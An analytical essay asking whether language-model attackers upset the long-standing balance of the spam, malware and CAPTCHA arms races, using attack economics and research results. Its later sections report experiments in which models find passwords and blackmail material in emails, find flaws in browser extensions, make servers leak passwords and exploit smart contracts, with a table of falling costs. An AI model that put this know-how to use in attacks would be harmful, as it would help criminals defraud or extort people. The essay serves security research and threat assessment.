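# Whether automated attackers break the equilibria of spam and malware arms races

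## Three arms races and the balances they reached

Spam filters, antivirus programs and CAPTCHAs defend against people who abuse other people's computers in bulk. Spam is unsolicited mass email sent to sell something, steal passwords or spread malware. Malware is software that harms or hijacks the machine it runs on. Computer viruses, which copy themselves from one program to another, are an early form. Websites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to stop anyone from opening thousands of free accounts with a script.

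Attackers found ways around each of these defences, defenders changed them, and attackers adapted again. After decades of this, attacks continued but most of them failed, and email, personal computers and free web accounts remained usable. The question is whether that will last once software does the attacker's work of writing the message or code, testing it against the defence, revising it and dealing with the victim. Such an automated attacker usually runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained to produce text and code and can also carry out tasks with tools.

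Attackers in all three races have used automation before. By the mid-1990s, virus writers had programs that disguised each copy of a virus differently. By 2008, spammers had software that reworded every message, and they could buy tools that solved CAPTCHAs. Defenders coped with all of it for a time. The ways they coped, and the parts of the attack that still needed a person, are a fair guide to what more thorough automation might change.

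### How each race went

One early defence against spam was the blocklist, a shared and constantly updated record of internet addresses known to send it. A receiving mail server checks the list before it accepts a message, so spammers who used the same few servers were soon blocked. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), spammers then began to relay their mail through other people's machines, which had clean records. This drove the growth of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals run or rent. Defenders were also filtering by content, so spammers used templates, which a program fills in from word lists to give every recipient a slightly different text. They also sent more spam, over 120 billion messages a day by one estimate at the time. Kanich and colleagues, who infiltrated a botnet called Storm to count the sales its spam produced, concluded that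 these defences and responses had changed how spammers deliver spam without much changing the spam problem.

Email defenders later added sender authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names. Attackers now send from services and accounts that pass these checks. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), a test of mail filters by the security publisher Virus Bulletin, highlights a fake domain-suspension notice that arrived as a genuine notification from Atlassian's Jira service, and a fraudulent purchase order sent from what looked like a hijacked Microsoft 365 business account.

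Early antivirus scanners searched each program on the disk for signatures, byte sequences that researchers had found in every copy of a known virus. This worked well, as Nachenberg recounts in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), until virus writers began encrypting the body of each copy with a different key. The short decryption routine stayed the same, so scanners searched for that instead. Virus writers then added a mutation engine, which wrote a new decryption routine for each copy. The resulting malware is called polymorphic because its form changes from copy to copy while its behavior stays the same. Searching for fixed bytes did not work against the more complex engines.

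Antivirus companies responded by running suspect programs inside a simulated computer, where they could do no damage. A virus had to decrypt itself to act, and the scanner could then find an ordinary signature in the simulated memory. Nachenberg, then an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, judged the polymorphic battle to be "under control" because virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while a researcher with the new technique could detect the viruses it produced in minutes or hours. Nachenberg also warned that entire classes of polymorphic virus escaped the technique and were potentially no harder to write.

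In 2009, Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues observed in *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* that traditional antivirus programs still relied mostly on file fingerprints and byte signatures, which polymorphic code evades easily. They proposed detecting malware by its behaviour. Their method records the requests that a known malicious program makes to the operating system, notes which requests use the results of others, and stops any unknown program that repeats the pattern. It relies on the assumption that malware can change its code but must keep behaving in mostly the same way to achieve its purpose, which Deng and Mirkovic state outright in *Malware Analysis Through High-level Behavior*.

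CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles of attacker and defender. In spam and malware, the attacker makes new instances and the defender has to recognise them. Recognition is almost always harder, so security arms races traditionally favour the attacker, as Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* in 2010. With a CAPTCHA, the website generates distorted text and the attacker has to recognise the letters. The history of Xrumer, a commercial tool for spamming web forums, is typical. Version 5.0, released in October 2008, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major message-board packages. The makers of two of those packages, phpBB and vBulletin, soon changed their CAPTCHAs and defeated it. In August 2009, Xrumer's author stopped relying on software alone and connected the tool to services where people solve CAPTCHAs for pay.

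Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs bypasses the test, which only checks that a human is answering. Paid human solvers dominated the CAPTCHA-solving market by 2010. Motoyama and colleagues thought that conscientious websites had largely won against software solvers, however, but that a technological breakthrough could reverse this.

Within a few years, Google, which runs the widely used reCAPTCHA service, found that AI could read even the most difficult distorted text with 99.8% accuracy (Shet, 2014, *Are you a robot?*). Google had by then added a risk analysis that considers how a visitor behaves before, during and after the test, and it began to let many visitors through with a single click. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) announced a version with no puzzle, which gives the website a score for how suspicious a visit looks and leaves the website to decide what to do. Google gave machine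 solving, not paid human solvers, as its reason for the shift, but a behavioural score affects both, because a correct answer no longer decides who gets through. In April 2026 Google presented a broader successor, which *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) links to the fraud that may come with AI agents acting on the open web.

Attackers did not win the spam and malware races outright, as they should have if recognition is so much harder than generation. The most likely reason is that defenders kept moving the test to something the attacker could not easily change. Antivirus researchers moved from examining the bytes of a file to examining the decrypted virus, and then to what the program does. Mail filterers moved from the wording of a message to the machine that sends it and the website it links to. Websites that used CAPTCHAs started with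 the generator's advantage but lost it once machines could read distorted text. When they turned to risk scoring, they took on the same recognition problem that mail filters have always had.

### What counts as a balance

An arms race is in equilibrium when attackers and defenders keep adapting but success rates, prices and losses stay within a stable range. The term has a weaker meaning here than in game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Saying that spam reached a balance therefore describes the historical record and doesn't require proof that either side chose its best strategy.

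A balance can last for years and still cost the public far more than it earns the attackers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million worldwide, or about one dollar for every hundred dollars of cost.

The best evidence of stability across cybercrime as a whole comes from *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, which repeated a 2012 study seven years later. By then phones had replaced PCs as the usual consumer device and many services had moved to the cloud, yet many patterns of crime looked fairly stable. In both studies, payment fraud and similar offences cost the typical citizen tens of euros or dollars a year, and the newer, purely computer-based crimes cost tens of cents. Defending against the platforms that support these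 crimes cost tens of dollars. Stable totals can hide a considerable shift from one crime to another. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, had become significant enough to mention, while Light Blue Touchpaper's blog summary of the work, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, reports a fall in crimes that infringe intellectual property, including the sale of patent-infringing drugs.

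If an equilibrium broke, miss rates would rise and stay high. A few months of higher miss rates would not show a break, because a successful new technique by attackers can cause them even when the equilibrium holds.

If a balance were breaking down, the price of a successful attack would fall, where success means a working account, an infected machine or a payment. By this measure, the CAPTCHA balance was already weakening before language models existed, since the price of a solution fell from about a cent in 2006 to as little as a tenth of a cent in 2010. A falling price is not conclusive by itself, though, because it can also mean that buyers have lost interest.

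Losses would also outgrow the activity under attack, so a record total should be compared with the size of that activity. Payment fraud more than doubled in value between the two cost studies, but it fell slightly as a share of all payments because the payment system had grown faster. On this measure, the balance had improved a little.

The sheer number of attacks is a poor indicator, and the reason lies in the arithmetic of getting past a filter.

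### Catch rates, miss rates and the profit on one message

The catch rate is the share of malicious items that a defence blocks, and the miss rate is the share that gets through. A false positive is a legitimate message, program or user that the defence blocks. The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a mail filter, because a filter could reach 100% by blocking everything. Virus Bulletin therefore ranks mail filters by their catch rate minus five times their false positive rate. In 2010 it subtracted three times the false positive rate.

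*VBSpam comparative review* (Grooten, 2010) reports that fourteen full products tested over the winter of 2009–10 caught between 95.94% and 99.65% of spam and wrongly blocked between 0.07% and 0.64% of legitimate mail. In May 2026, Răileanu and Luca found that the nine certified products caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of spam and wrongly blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate emails. Two versions of the filter Rspamd caught only 68% and 93%, so the good results apply to well-run commercial filters rather than to spam filters in general.

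These figures may not show a sixteen-year trend. Grooten warned that a 98% catch rate in one test need not mean the same in another, or predict what a customer will see. Most of the spam in both tests came from Project Honey Pot, which supplies spam samples. The 2010 filters did much worse on spam sent to Virus Bulletin's own working addresses. SpamTitan, which had the highest overall catch rate, missed 0.10% of the Project Honey Pot spam and 2.87% of the spam sent to those addresses.

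That last comparison is in miss rates on purpose. In catch rates it reads 99.90% against 97.13%, which looks like a small difference. The attacker earns only from what gets through, and a simple equation makes this plain:

**profit per message = (1 − f) × c × v − s**

- *f* is the catch rate, so (1 − *f*) is the miss rate.
- *c* is the conversion rate among delivered messages: the share that end in a sale, an infection or a payment.
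- *v* is the value of one conversion to the attacker.
- *s* is the cost of sending one more message once the tools exist, in other words the marginal cost.

Kanich and colleagues give the same condition for any direct marketing, including postal advertising, except that they count conversions per message sent. Their conversion rate therefore includes the filter's effect, which is shown separately here.

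A spammer who wants 1,000 messages to reach inboxes has to send 50,000 if the filter catches 98% of spam, and a million if it catches 99.9%. That improvement of 1.9 percentage points multiplies the number of messages the spammer has to send by twenty. The same improvement to a filter that catches only half of all spam would cut deliveries by less than 4%. Conversely, a filter that slips from 99.9% to 98% multiplies the attacker's income by twenty.

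The number of attacks is a poor measure of how many get through. Sending spam costs almost nothing, so a spammer can respond to a better filter by sending more. The volume of spam may then rise sharply while the number of messages people see stays flat.

Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of under $80 to send a million spam messages, compared with $250 to $1,000 for a thousand pieces of postal advertising. Assume, for illustration, that a million messages cost $80 and each sale earns the spammer $50. If filters catch 98% of the messages, the campaign breaks even when one in 12,500 of those that get through leads to a sale. If they catch 99.9%, it needs one in 625. Filters can therefore make spam unprofitable without blocking all of it, by raising the break-even conversion rate above the rate at which recipients buy.

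The equation fits the other two races with small changes. For malware, *f* is the share of copies that security software blocks. For CAPTCHAs, *f* is the share of attempts that the website rejects, *v* is the value of a fraudulent account, and *s* includes whatever the attacker pays for a solution. The equation is crude because it leaves out fixed costs, such as the months of work it takes to build a mutation engine, and treats its terms as independent. In practice, the terms affect each other. A message tailored to one person may be more likely to get past the filter and more persuasive, but it used to take someone an hour to write.

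### What automation can cheapen

Automation can lower the cost of producing an attack, adapting it to the defence, or acting on the victim, and each of these costs appears in a different part of the equation.

Automation that makes production cheaper lowers *s*, as botnets, templates and mutation engines all did. Bulk spammers have little left to gain from it, because sending a million messages already costs only $80. For the tailored message that took an hour to produce, automation could save almost the whole cost.

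Cheaper adaptation lowers *f*, and the gains to attackers are larger here, given how much a drop from 99.9% to 98% is worth. In all three histories, adaptation was mostly done by people, who had to notice that the defence had changed, work out why the attack now failed, and build something new. Nachenberg was optimistic because this took attackers months, while defenders could respond in minutes. If an attacker's software can also test and revise in minutes, defenders lose that advantage unless they speed up too.

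Acting on the victim covers everything after delivery, such as keeping up a conversation, moving through a company's network or persuading someone to approve a transfer. Automating this work could raise *c* and *v*, or let one criminal handle far more victims at once. Mass spam mostly skipped this work and relied on the few people who would click and buy on their own.

One view is that the balance holds, because defenders automate too and cheap attacks still face obstacles that software does not remove, such as getting the money out. A second is that it breaks, because a shortage of human labour kept attacks either crude or rare, and automation has ended that shortage. A third is that a new balance forms in which most attacks fail again, but with a greater burden that falls largely on people other than the attackers and the firms that sell the defences.

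## The case that the balance holds

People who expect the balance to hold argue that a language model that writes better and for less money saves attackers little, because templates and mutation engines had made the writing almost free long before such models existed. The attacker still has to do the expensive parts, which are getting a mail server to accept the message, finding someone who responds, and collecting the money.

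The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so the main defences against misuse have to operate downstream of the model. Mail filters and banks' fraud checks already do, and much of what they check depends little on how well the attacker writes.

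The best evidence for this view dates from the spring of 2008, when researchers observed a large spam campaign from the inside for a few weeks.

### What 347 million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how many spam messages it takes to make one sale. Outsiders can't work that out, and the researchers could not reasonably send hundreds of millions of spam messages themselves, so they used a campaign that was already running.

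In the Storm botnet, ordinary infected PCs, called workers, sent the spam. They got their orders through other infected PCs, called proxies, which passed messages to and from a few master servers that the criminals probably ran directly. Storm turned a newly infected machine into a proxy if other computers could reach it from the internet, so the researchers ran eight infected machines of their own as proxies in a controlled environment, and 75,869 workers connected to them. As orders passed through, the researchers' software replaced links to the criminals' websites with links to copies the researchers had built. It also added test accounts to the address lists to show what spam reached an inbox.

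One of the copies was an online pharmacy that sold mainly "male-enhancement" drugs. It worked normally up to the checkout button, which returned an error, and the researchers counted a click on that button as a sale. Another imitated the fake greeting-card site that Storm used to infect new machines, but offered a harmless program that reported back once and quit. The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that the same people would have received the same spam anyway, and that the links were now safe.

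| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million, or 23.8% | 21.1 million, or 25.2% | 10.1 million, or 25.2% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages sent per conversion | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

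More than three-quarters of the pharmacy messages never reached a mail server that would accept them, because the address was dead, the sending machine was on a blocklist, or something else went wrong. Among the messages that servers did accept, about one in 7,900 produced a visit, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy. On the greeting-card sites, about one visitor in twelve ran the program. People who had already clicked on a spam link seem to have been much more willing to run a free program than to pay for something.

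The table has no row for messages that reached an inbox because the researchers could not see every recipient's filter, but their test accounts give some idea. Gmail let through about one pharmacy message in 14,600, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none, while the commercial filter in the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. If every recipient had been behind Gmail's filter, only about 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of them would have had to produce a visit, which isn't believable. Most of the visits must have come from people who had much weaker filters or who went through their junk folders. Kanich and colleagues found a sizeable group of mail domains that seemed to have no effective filtering at all. So the balance of 2008 protected customers of the big webmail providers very well, and spammers relied largely on reaching everyone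 else.

Sending spam also got machines blocklisted. Of 40,864 worker machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and the rest were typically listed within an hour and a half. Better-written messages don't help when the mail server refuses to accept mail from the machine sending them.

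The history of another botnet, Rustock, supports the same conclusion. Rao and Reiley report that it had infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day. When Microsoft and its partners got court orders and seized its control servers in March 2011, the world's spam fell by a third. Spammers could still write spam, but they had lost a means of sending it. They could also send from free webmail accounts, but in 2011 Yahoo, which had about 2.5 million sign-ups a day, closed a quarter of new accounts immediately and another quarter within a week.

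The 28 purchases would have totaled $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which implies revenue of roughly $7,000 a day for the whole pharmacy campaign, or $9,500 on days when it was active. If the campaign had run without a break for a year, it would have taken in about $3.5 million. Pharmacies paid spammers commissions of around 40 to 50%, so the spammer's share would have been about $1.75 million. That is a decent income, but far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had been widely quoted as attributing to Storm's spam.

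These numbers are rough. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the total by a third or more in either direction. The sales were attempted purchases, which may not all have ended in payment. The yearly figure is extrapolated from 26 days of data, which Kanich and colleagues called "an admittedly dangerous assumption". They also strongly warned other researchers against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions about other spam. The rates are safest to use for judging whether this campaign could cover its costs.

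### What free text is worth

At the retail price of about $80 per million messages, the 12.4 million messages behind each sale would have cost about $1,000 to send. The average order was just under $100, and the spammer's commission was half of that, about $49, so a spammer who rented delivery at this price would have lost roughly $950 on every sale. Delivery would still have cost about $620 per sale at $50 per million, and about $250 at $20 per million, which is five times the commission.

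Storm still sent pharmacy spam, so presumably somebody was making money. The researchers suggested that the people who ran the botnet also sold the pills, and so paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy spam and the spam that spread Storm went to virtually the same mix of email domains, and both used addresses harvested from infected PCs. Neither was true of the smaller campaigns on the network. If so, the main cost of sending was the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed at "two or three good programmers". They found this encouraging, because if only an organisation that did everything itself could make a profit, then margins were thin and a new defence could hurt the business.

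Suppose that a spammer had paid a copywriter $1,000 for the campaign's text, and that a language model would have written it for free. If the intercepted messages were 1.5% of the total, the campaign consisted of about 23 billion messages, and the copywriter's fee was about four cents per million. Free text would have lowered the break-even value of a sale, which was about $1,000, by roughly 50 cents.

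Better text could still have raised some spammers' profits. If the model's version had doubled the response rate, a spammer who rented delivery would have needed 6.2 million messages per sale, and the break-even sale would have dropped to about $500. That spammer would still have lost money, since breaking even required a twentyfold improvement. The owners of Storm had already paid for delivery, so doubling the response would have doubled their income, adding about $1.75 million a year. The claim that writing was never the bottleneck is therefore right about the cost of writing, but it does not by itself rule out gains from more persuasive text.

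There is a fair case that the balance holds, at least for spam that sells pills. The wording of an email affects only whether the recipient clicks. Whether the visitor then buys depends on the product, the price and the look of the website, and 375 out of 376 visitors left without trying to pay. A rise in the filters' catch rate from 98% to 99% would also cancel out a doubled response.

Some evidence suggests that filters had already had a much larger effect than that. Kanich and colleagues mention Howard Carmack, a spammer whose conversion rate became public in 2003. He sent ten million messages for a herbal stimulant and made a sale for roughly every 2,800. Storm needed more than 4,000 times as many messages per sale. One spammer's results for a different product are weak evidence, and buyers may have become warier in the five years between. But worse writing by spammers does not explain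 a fall this large, and most of it probably came from mail servers and filters blocking messages.

### A large nuisance and a small trade

If Storm was at all typical, spam as a whole should have been a poor business for its size, and Rao and Reiley found that it was. They estimated that spam costs almost $20 billion a year and brings in revenue of about $200 million, but they drew the two figures from quite different kinds of evidence.

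The cost estimate includes costs to both users and the companies that carry mail. Users spend time deleting spam and sometimes miss a legitimate message because a filter misfiled it, as Justin Rao explained to Wood (2012) in *The surprising economics of spam*. Mail companies pay for spam-prevention services and server hardware, and according to Rao and Reiley they need more than five times the capacity they would need without spam. For revenue, the economists relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations, so their total is not independent of studies like the one of Storm.

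The cost figure is less certain than the revenue figure. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the users' share is the number of spam messages that get past filters multiplied by the cost of dealing with each one. Adding or subtracting a second per message therefore changes the annual total a great deal. The revenue figure is also uncertain, and the same post, by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, gives it as around $300 million. Even if the true cost were only a fifth of the estimate, spam would still have cost its victims twenty dollars for every dollar it brought in. Since the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue, the worldwide ratio is probably higher than the published one.

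Spam revenue of $200 million a year came to roughly $5.50 per million messages, as spammers were sending about 100 billion messages a day at the time. The Storm pharmacy campaign took in about $7.90 per million. Both figures are before costs, and both are far below the $80 it cost to have a million messages delivered. Spammers made only this much even with nearly free text and their own botnets to send it, so making the text entirely free seems unlikely to make spam highly profitable.

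But revenue stayed low because companies kept paying for defenses. Rao and Reiley note that the cost to the public would be much higher if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology, and their working paper links the concentration of email in a few large providers partly to economies of scale in fighting spam. Expecting the balance to hold therefore means assuming that companies will keep paying.

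### Attacks that never happen

Unlike spam, many possible attacks hardly ever happen, and the reason matters for interpreting demonstrations of new attacks by AI.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) begin *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* by observing that most of the two billion people using the internet ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% used the same password for more than one account. Yet by the available estimates, fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year. The common saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link would imply that nearly everyone should have been robbed repeatedly.

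Their answer is that the saying describes one attacker who studies one victim. Somebody who wants to rob a particular person can look for that person's worst mistake and use it. An attacker who goes after a million strangers can't do this, because studying each of them costs far more than sending all of them the same thing. Such an attacker picks one method, tries it on everybody, and gets the average result:

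**expected gain = (1 − b) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)**

- *b* is the chance that the bank or another service stops the fraud.
- *pᵢ* is the chance that user *i* succumbs to the attack.
- *Gᵢ* is what the attacker gains from that user.
- *C(N)* is the cost of attacking all *N* users.

An attacker's profit depends on the total return from everyone targeted, including the people on whom the attack fails. Each careful user lowers that total slightly. If enough users are careful, the attack loses money and attackers stop using it, which protects careless users too.

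Florêncio and Herley consider an attack on people who use their dog's name as a bank password. They assume that 1% of users do this, and that software can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. An attacker who tries the whole population then gets into one account per million people. The trick is so simple that others will think of it, and if a hundred attackers try it, they all break into the same account and have to share the money. If the account holds $100, each attacker makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked, which is one-eightieth of the 2008 price of sending one spam message.

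They apply the same arithmetic to an attack that sounds much more alarming, in which a thief steals Facebook passwords and tries them at banks. Some of those passwords will open a bank account, but the thief also has to find out which bank each person uses and what their username is. Software has to do this for thousands of people, most of whom use a different password at the bank. If the password matches for 1% of the stolen accounts and software can work out the username for 1%, a thousand stolen accounts give the thief a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single bank account. The bank may still stop the transfer.

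The strongest theoretical support for the view that the balance holds is that criminals tend to drop attacks that don't pay. A demonstration that an AI system can break into somebody's account shows that the attack works on that person under those conditions, but it is little evidence of whether the attack would pay across a million people. Criminals may also ignore a profitable attack if another pays better. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a clever published attack on the PIN check of European bank cards, which thieves had little reason to use while European shops still accepted American cards that had no PIN.

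The theory has a weakness: it can explain almost any missing attack after the fact by citing poor average returns. The percentages in the dog's-name example are also assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument, not measurements. Still, the general argument seems right to the extent that attackers want money and attack in bulk, which was true of most threats to ordinary users in 2011.

### Where the argument is weakest

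All of this evidence concerns people who sell the same products to the same buyers in the same way. Any of the sellers, products, buyers or methods could change.

Storm's pharmacy campaign could not have paid for rented delivery, because each sale earned the spammer $49 and would have had to earn $1,000. Hardly anyone will spend enough on mail-order pills to close that gap, but companies routinely pay invoices for far more. A fake invoice sent to 347 million random addresses would probably do no better than the pills did, because it has to reach someone who can pay it and look like a bill that person was expecting. Meeting those conditions used to take a person some research, so criminals targeted relatively few companies this way. We can't tell from the pharmacy figures what happens when software does the research.

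The crowd matters because Florêncio and Herley assume that the attacker knows nothing about anyone in it beforehand. Their model explicitly leaves out attackers who know their victim or are after one particular person. For everyone else, they rely on target selection being "costly and hard", and they say it would clearly be impractical for a thief to read through a thousand stolen Facebook accounts for hints about people's banks. That was true in 2011, when a person would have had to read them, but a language model can do it now.

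As a rough estimate, suppose that software that reads well can find the dog's name for 10% of users instead of 1%, and the bank username for 10% as well. The attacker now gets into a hundred accounts per million people instead of one. If each account holds $100 and a hundred attackers share the total, each attacker's return rises to a hundredth of a cent per person attacked, slightly more than the 2008 price of sending one spam message. For the attack to be profitable, the software would have to do all its reading about each person for less than a hundredth of a cent, and the bank would have to let the transfers through.

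## The case that the balance breaks

The dog's-name attack fails because studying a million people one at a time takes too much work. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models would soon make this practical. They wrote that computer crime had been fairly stable for a decade and that models could "upend this equilibrium".

The argument concerns criminals who want money and have some technical skill, such as ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. It leaves out government hackers, who can already pay for all the human expertise they need.

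### Breadth or depth

Attackers used to have to choose between attacking many targets and studying one closely. Spammers using the Storm botnet sent one generic attack to as many people as possible. A gang could instead spend weeks studying one bank, but only if the bank was rich enough to justify the work.

The same choice decided which software criminals attacked. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Writing an exploit requires understanding the program, which takes much the same work whether it has a thousand users or ten million. Popular programs are harder to break, but they offer far more victims. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.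 Criminals therefore concentrated on popular software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained components that attackers have so far had little reason to study.

Carlini and colleagues express this as a simple model, adapted from earlier work on ransomware:

**value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

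"Profit per exploit" here means what the attacker makes from each user or device. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit costs $50,000 and earns $5 per user, so the attacker needs 10,000 users to break even. If tailoring the attack to each victim raises the profit to $500 per user, 100 users are enough, and a little-known program becomes worth attacking. Reducing the exploit's cost to $500 would also lower the break-even point to 100 users at the original $5 profit, or to one user at the $500 profit.

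Automation could improve every term for the attacker. A model that reads a victim's files can look for whatever that person would pay most to get back or keep quiet, which raises the profit. It can also adapt one attack to many different systems, which raises the number affected. Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of their own test servers, which ran different web software written in four programming languages. Given the same instructions each time, the model altered all five to leak users' passwords, though it failed to restart one. Finally, a model can help find the flaw, which lowers the cost.

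### What a model found in old emails

For the first term, the researchers used half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. These public emails stand in for what a criminal might find on a hijacked computer.

The researchers first searched for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers. Companies already have software that detects these to prevent leaks. Running it on the whole collection cost about $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but nearly a third of the items it flagged as passwords were something else. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, and fewer than one in twenty of their hits were false. The researchers calculated that the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the attacker, assuming that removing false hits cost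 nothing. They also warned that people emailed passwords far more often in Enron's day, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the totals.

The gap widened in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents, the older software found 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. With the model, criminals could use one search for every country instead of building a separate one for each.

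In the second search, the researchers looked for blackmail material, which older software could not do. They gave a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each employee's emails in turn and asked it to describe everyone that employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one married trader was having an affair with a colleague. The evidence was spread across many messages, in which the trader discussed groceries and errands with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another. A keyword search would probably have missed it.

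Reading all the emails this way cost several thousand dollars and turned up one affair. A blackmailer would have had to collect that much from one man just to break even. A search of a million web images had similarly poor economics. At about a cent per image, it cost some $10,000 and found 12 that actually contained sensitive financial information, or more than $800 for each one found.

### Flaws in software that few people use

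To test the cost term, Carlini and colleagues picked 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to report any vulnerabilities. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity.

The model's work cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 to people who reported flaws of the same general type, and a flaw that reaches fewer than a thousand people should be worth far less than that to a criminal.

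The $270 also excludes the cost of checking the model's reports. The model could not yet build working exploits for these flaws, so people had to check which reports were correct. If each report took an expert one hour at $50, an illustrative assumption, the checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. Human labour would then still have been the main expense in 2025, even though the model did the searching.

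Such flaws may also stay open for a long time. When the researchers who ran the experiment wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem. Criminals had ignored these programs, and so had honest security researchers, who earn little money or recognition for finding flaws in them.

### Why a criminal can put up with errors

A hospital or a bank might reasonably refuse to use a language model that fails a tenth of the time. Carlini and colleagues argue that a criminal has much less reason to care. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the flaw never existed, the criminal loses only 10% of the return.

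This is correct for income but underestimates the effect on profit. In the illustrative example, an exploit that cost $50,000 and reached 12,000 users at $5 each would bring in $60,000, leaving a profit of $10,000. A 10% failure rate would reduce income by $6,000, wiping out more than half of that profit. Criminals can therefore remain profitable despite errors when their margins are wide, but in 2025 the margins on these attacks were thin or negative.

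A better reason for tolerating errors is that an attacker can often try again. In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), Carlini notes that attackers can easily tell whether an exploit has worked, so only the best of many attempts matters. Given thirty tries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 66% of the known flaws in a collection of about a thousand programs. Retrying is safest in private, on a copy of the program, and riskier with people. Carlini and colleagues mention that someone who sees through a phishing message from a friend's hijacked account may warn the friend, which could end the whole attack.

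Some attacks fail even when the model makes no mistakes. In another test, the researchers gave a model control of a logged-in web page of an international bank and told it to send $500 to a particular recipient. It completed the necessary 11 clicks and seven form entries for about $3. But the bank asks customers to confirm any transfer to a new recipient in a second way, so a real thief would have got nothing.

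### The attacker's sums in late 2026

Carlini and colleagues conceded that most of their attacks were probably still too expensive to make money, but they expected that to change because "while humans do not get cheaper over time, language models do". They cited an estimate that the price of a given level of ability had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 over three years. This understated their case, because Epoch AI, the research group that made the estimate, gives those figures as the fall per year. Epoch AI cautions, however, that the fastest drops were recent and may not continue.

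Prices have kept falling since. The price of a single model is a better measure of this than average spending, which has fallen partly because customers are switching to simpler models (Fortune, 2026). Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The bank test used about a million tokens at $3, so the same reading would now cost a fifteenth as much.

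| Test | Model cost in 2025 | At a fifteenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in one bank transfer | $3 | $0.20 |
| Searching 200 browser extensions | $270 | $18 |
| Each serious flaw found in them | $90 | $6 |
| Finding one secret fit for blackmail | $3,000 or more | $200 or more |

The last column assumes that GPT-5.6 Luna can do what the best models did in early 2025, which seems likely after more than a year of progress, that its safeguards would not block the work, and that every part of the cost fell in proportion. Even if the true costs are two or three times higher, one modest payment could now cover the blackmail search, which used to be a clear loss.

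The cheapest attacks on the largest groups of people are still unprofitable. The thief looking for dogs' names could spend at most a hundredth of a cent on each person. At $0.20 per million tokens, that buys 500 tokens, or a little under 400 words, which covers only a small part of a Facebook account. Falling prices first help attackers whose victims are each worth at least a few dollars.

Better models have also begun to remove the human checking that made the extension test so laborious. The clearest example involves smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran AI agents against 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain so that no real money moved. An agent based on GPT-5 found two new vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for both. Examining all the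 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and the exploits would have brought in $3,694, a profit of $109 per exploit before paying anyone to build or run the agent.

A margin that thin is sensitive to costs. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, the profit per exploit would rise from $109 to about $1,300. This estimate is rough because the 70% figure covers only successful exploits, and most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

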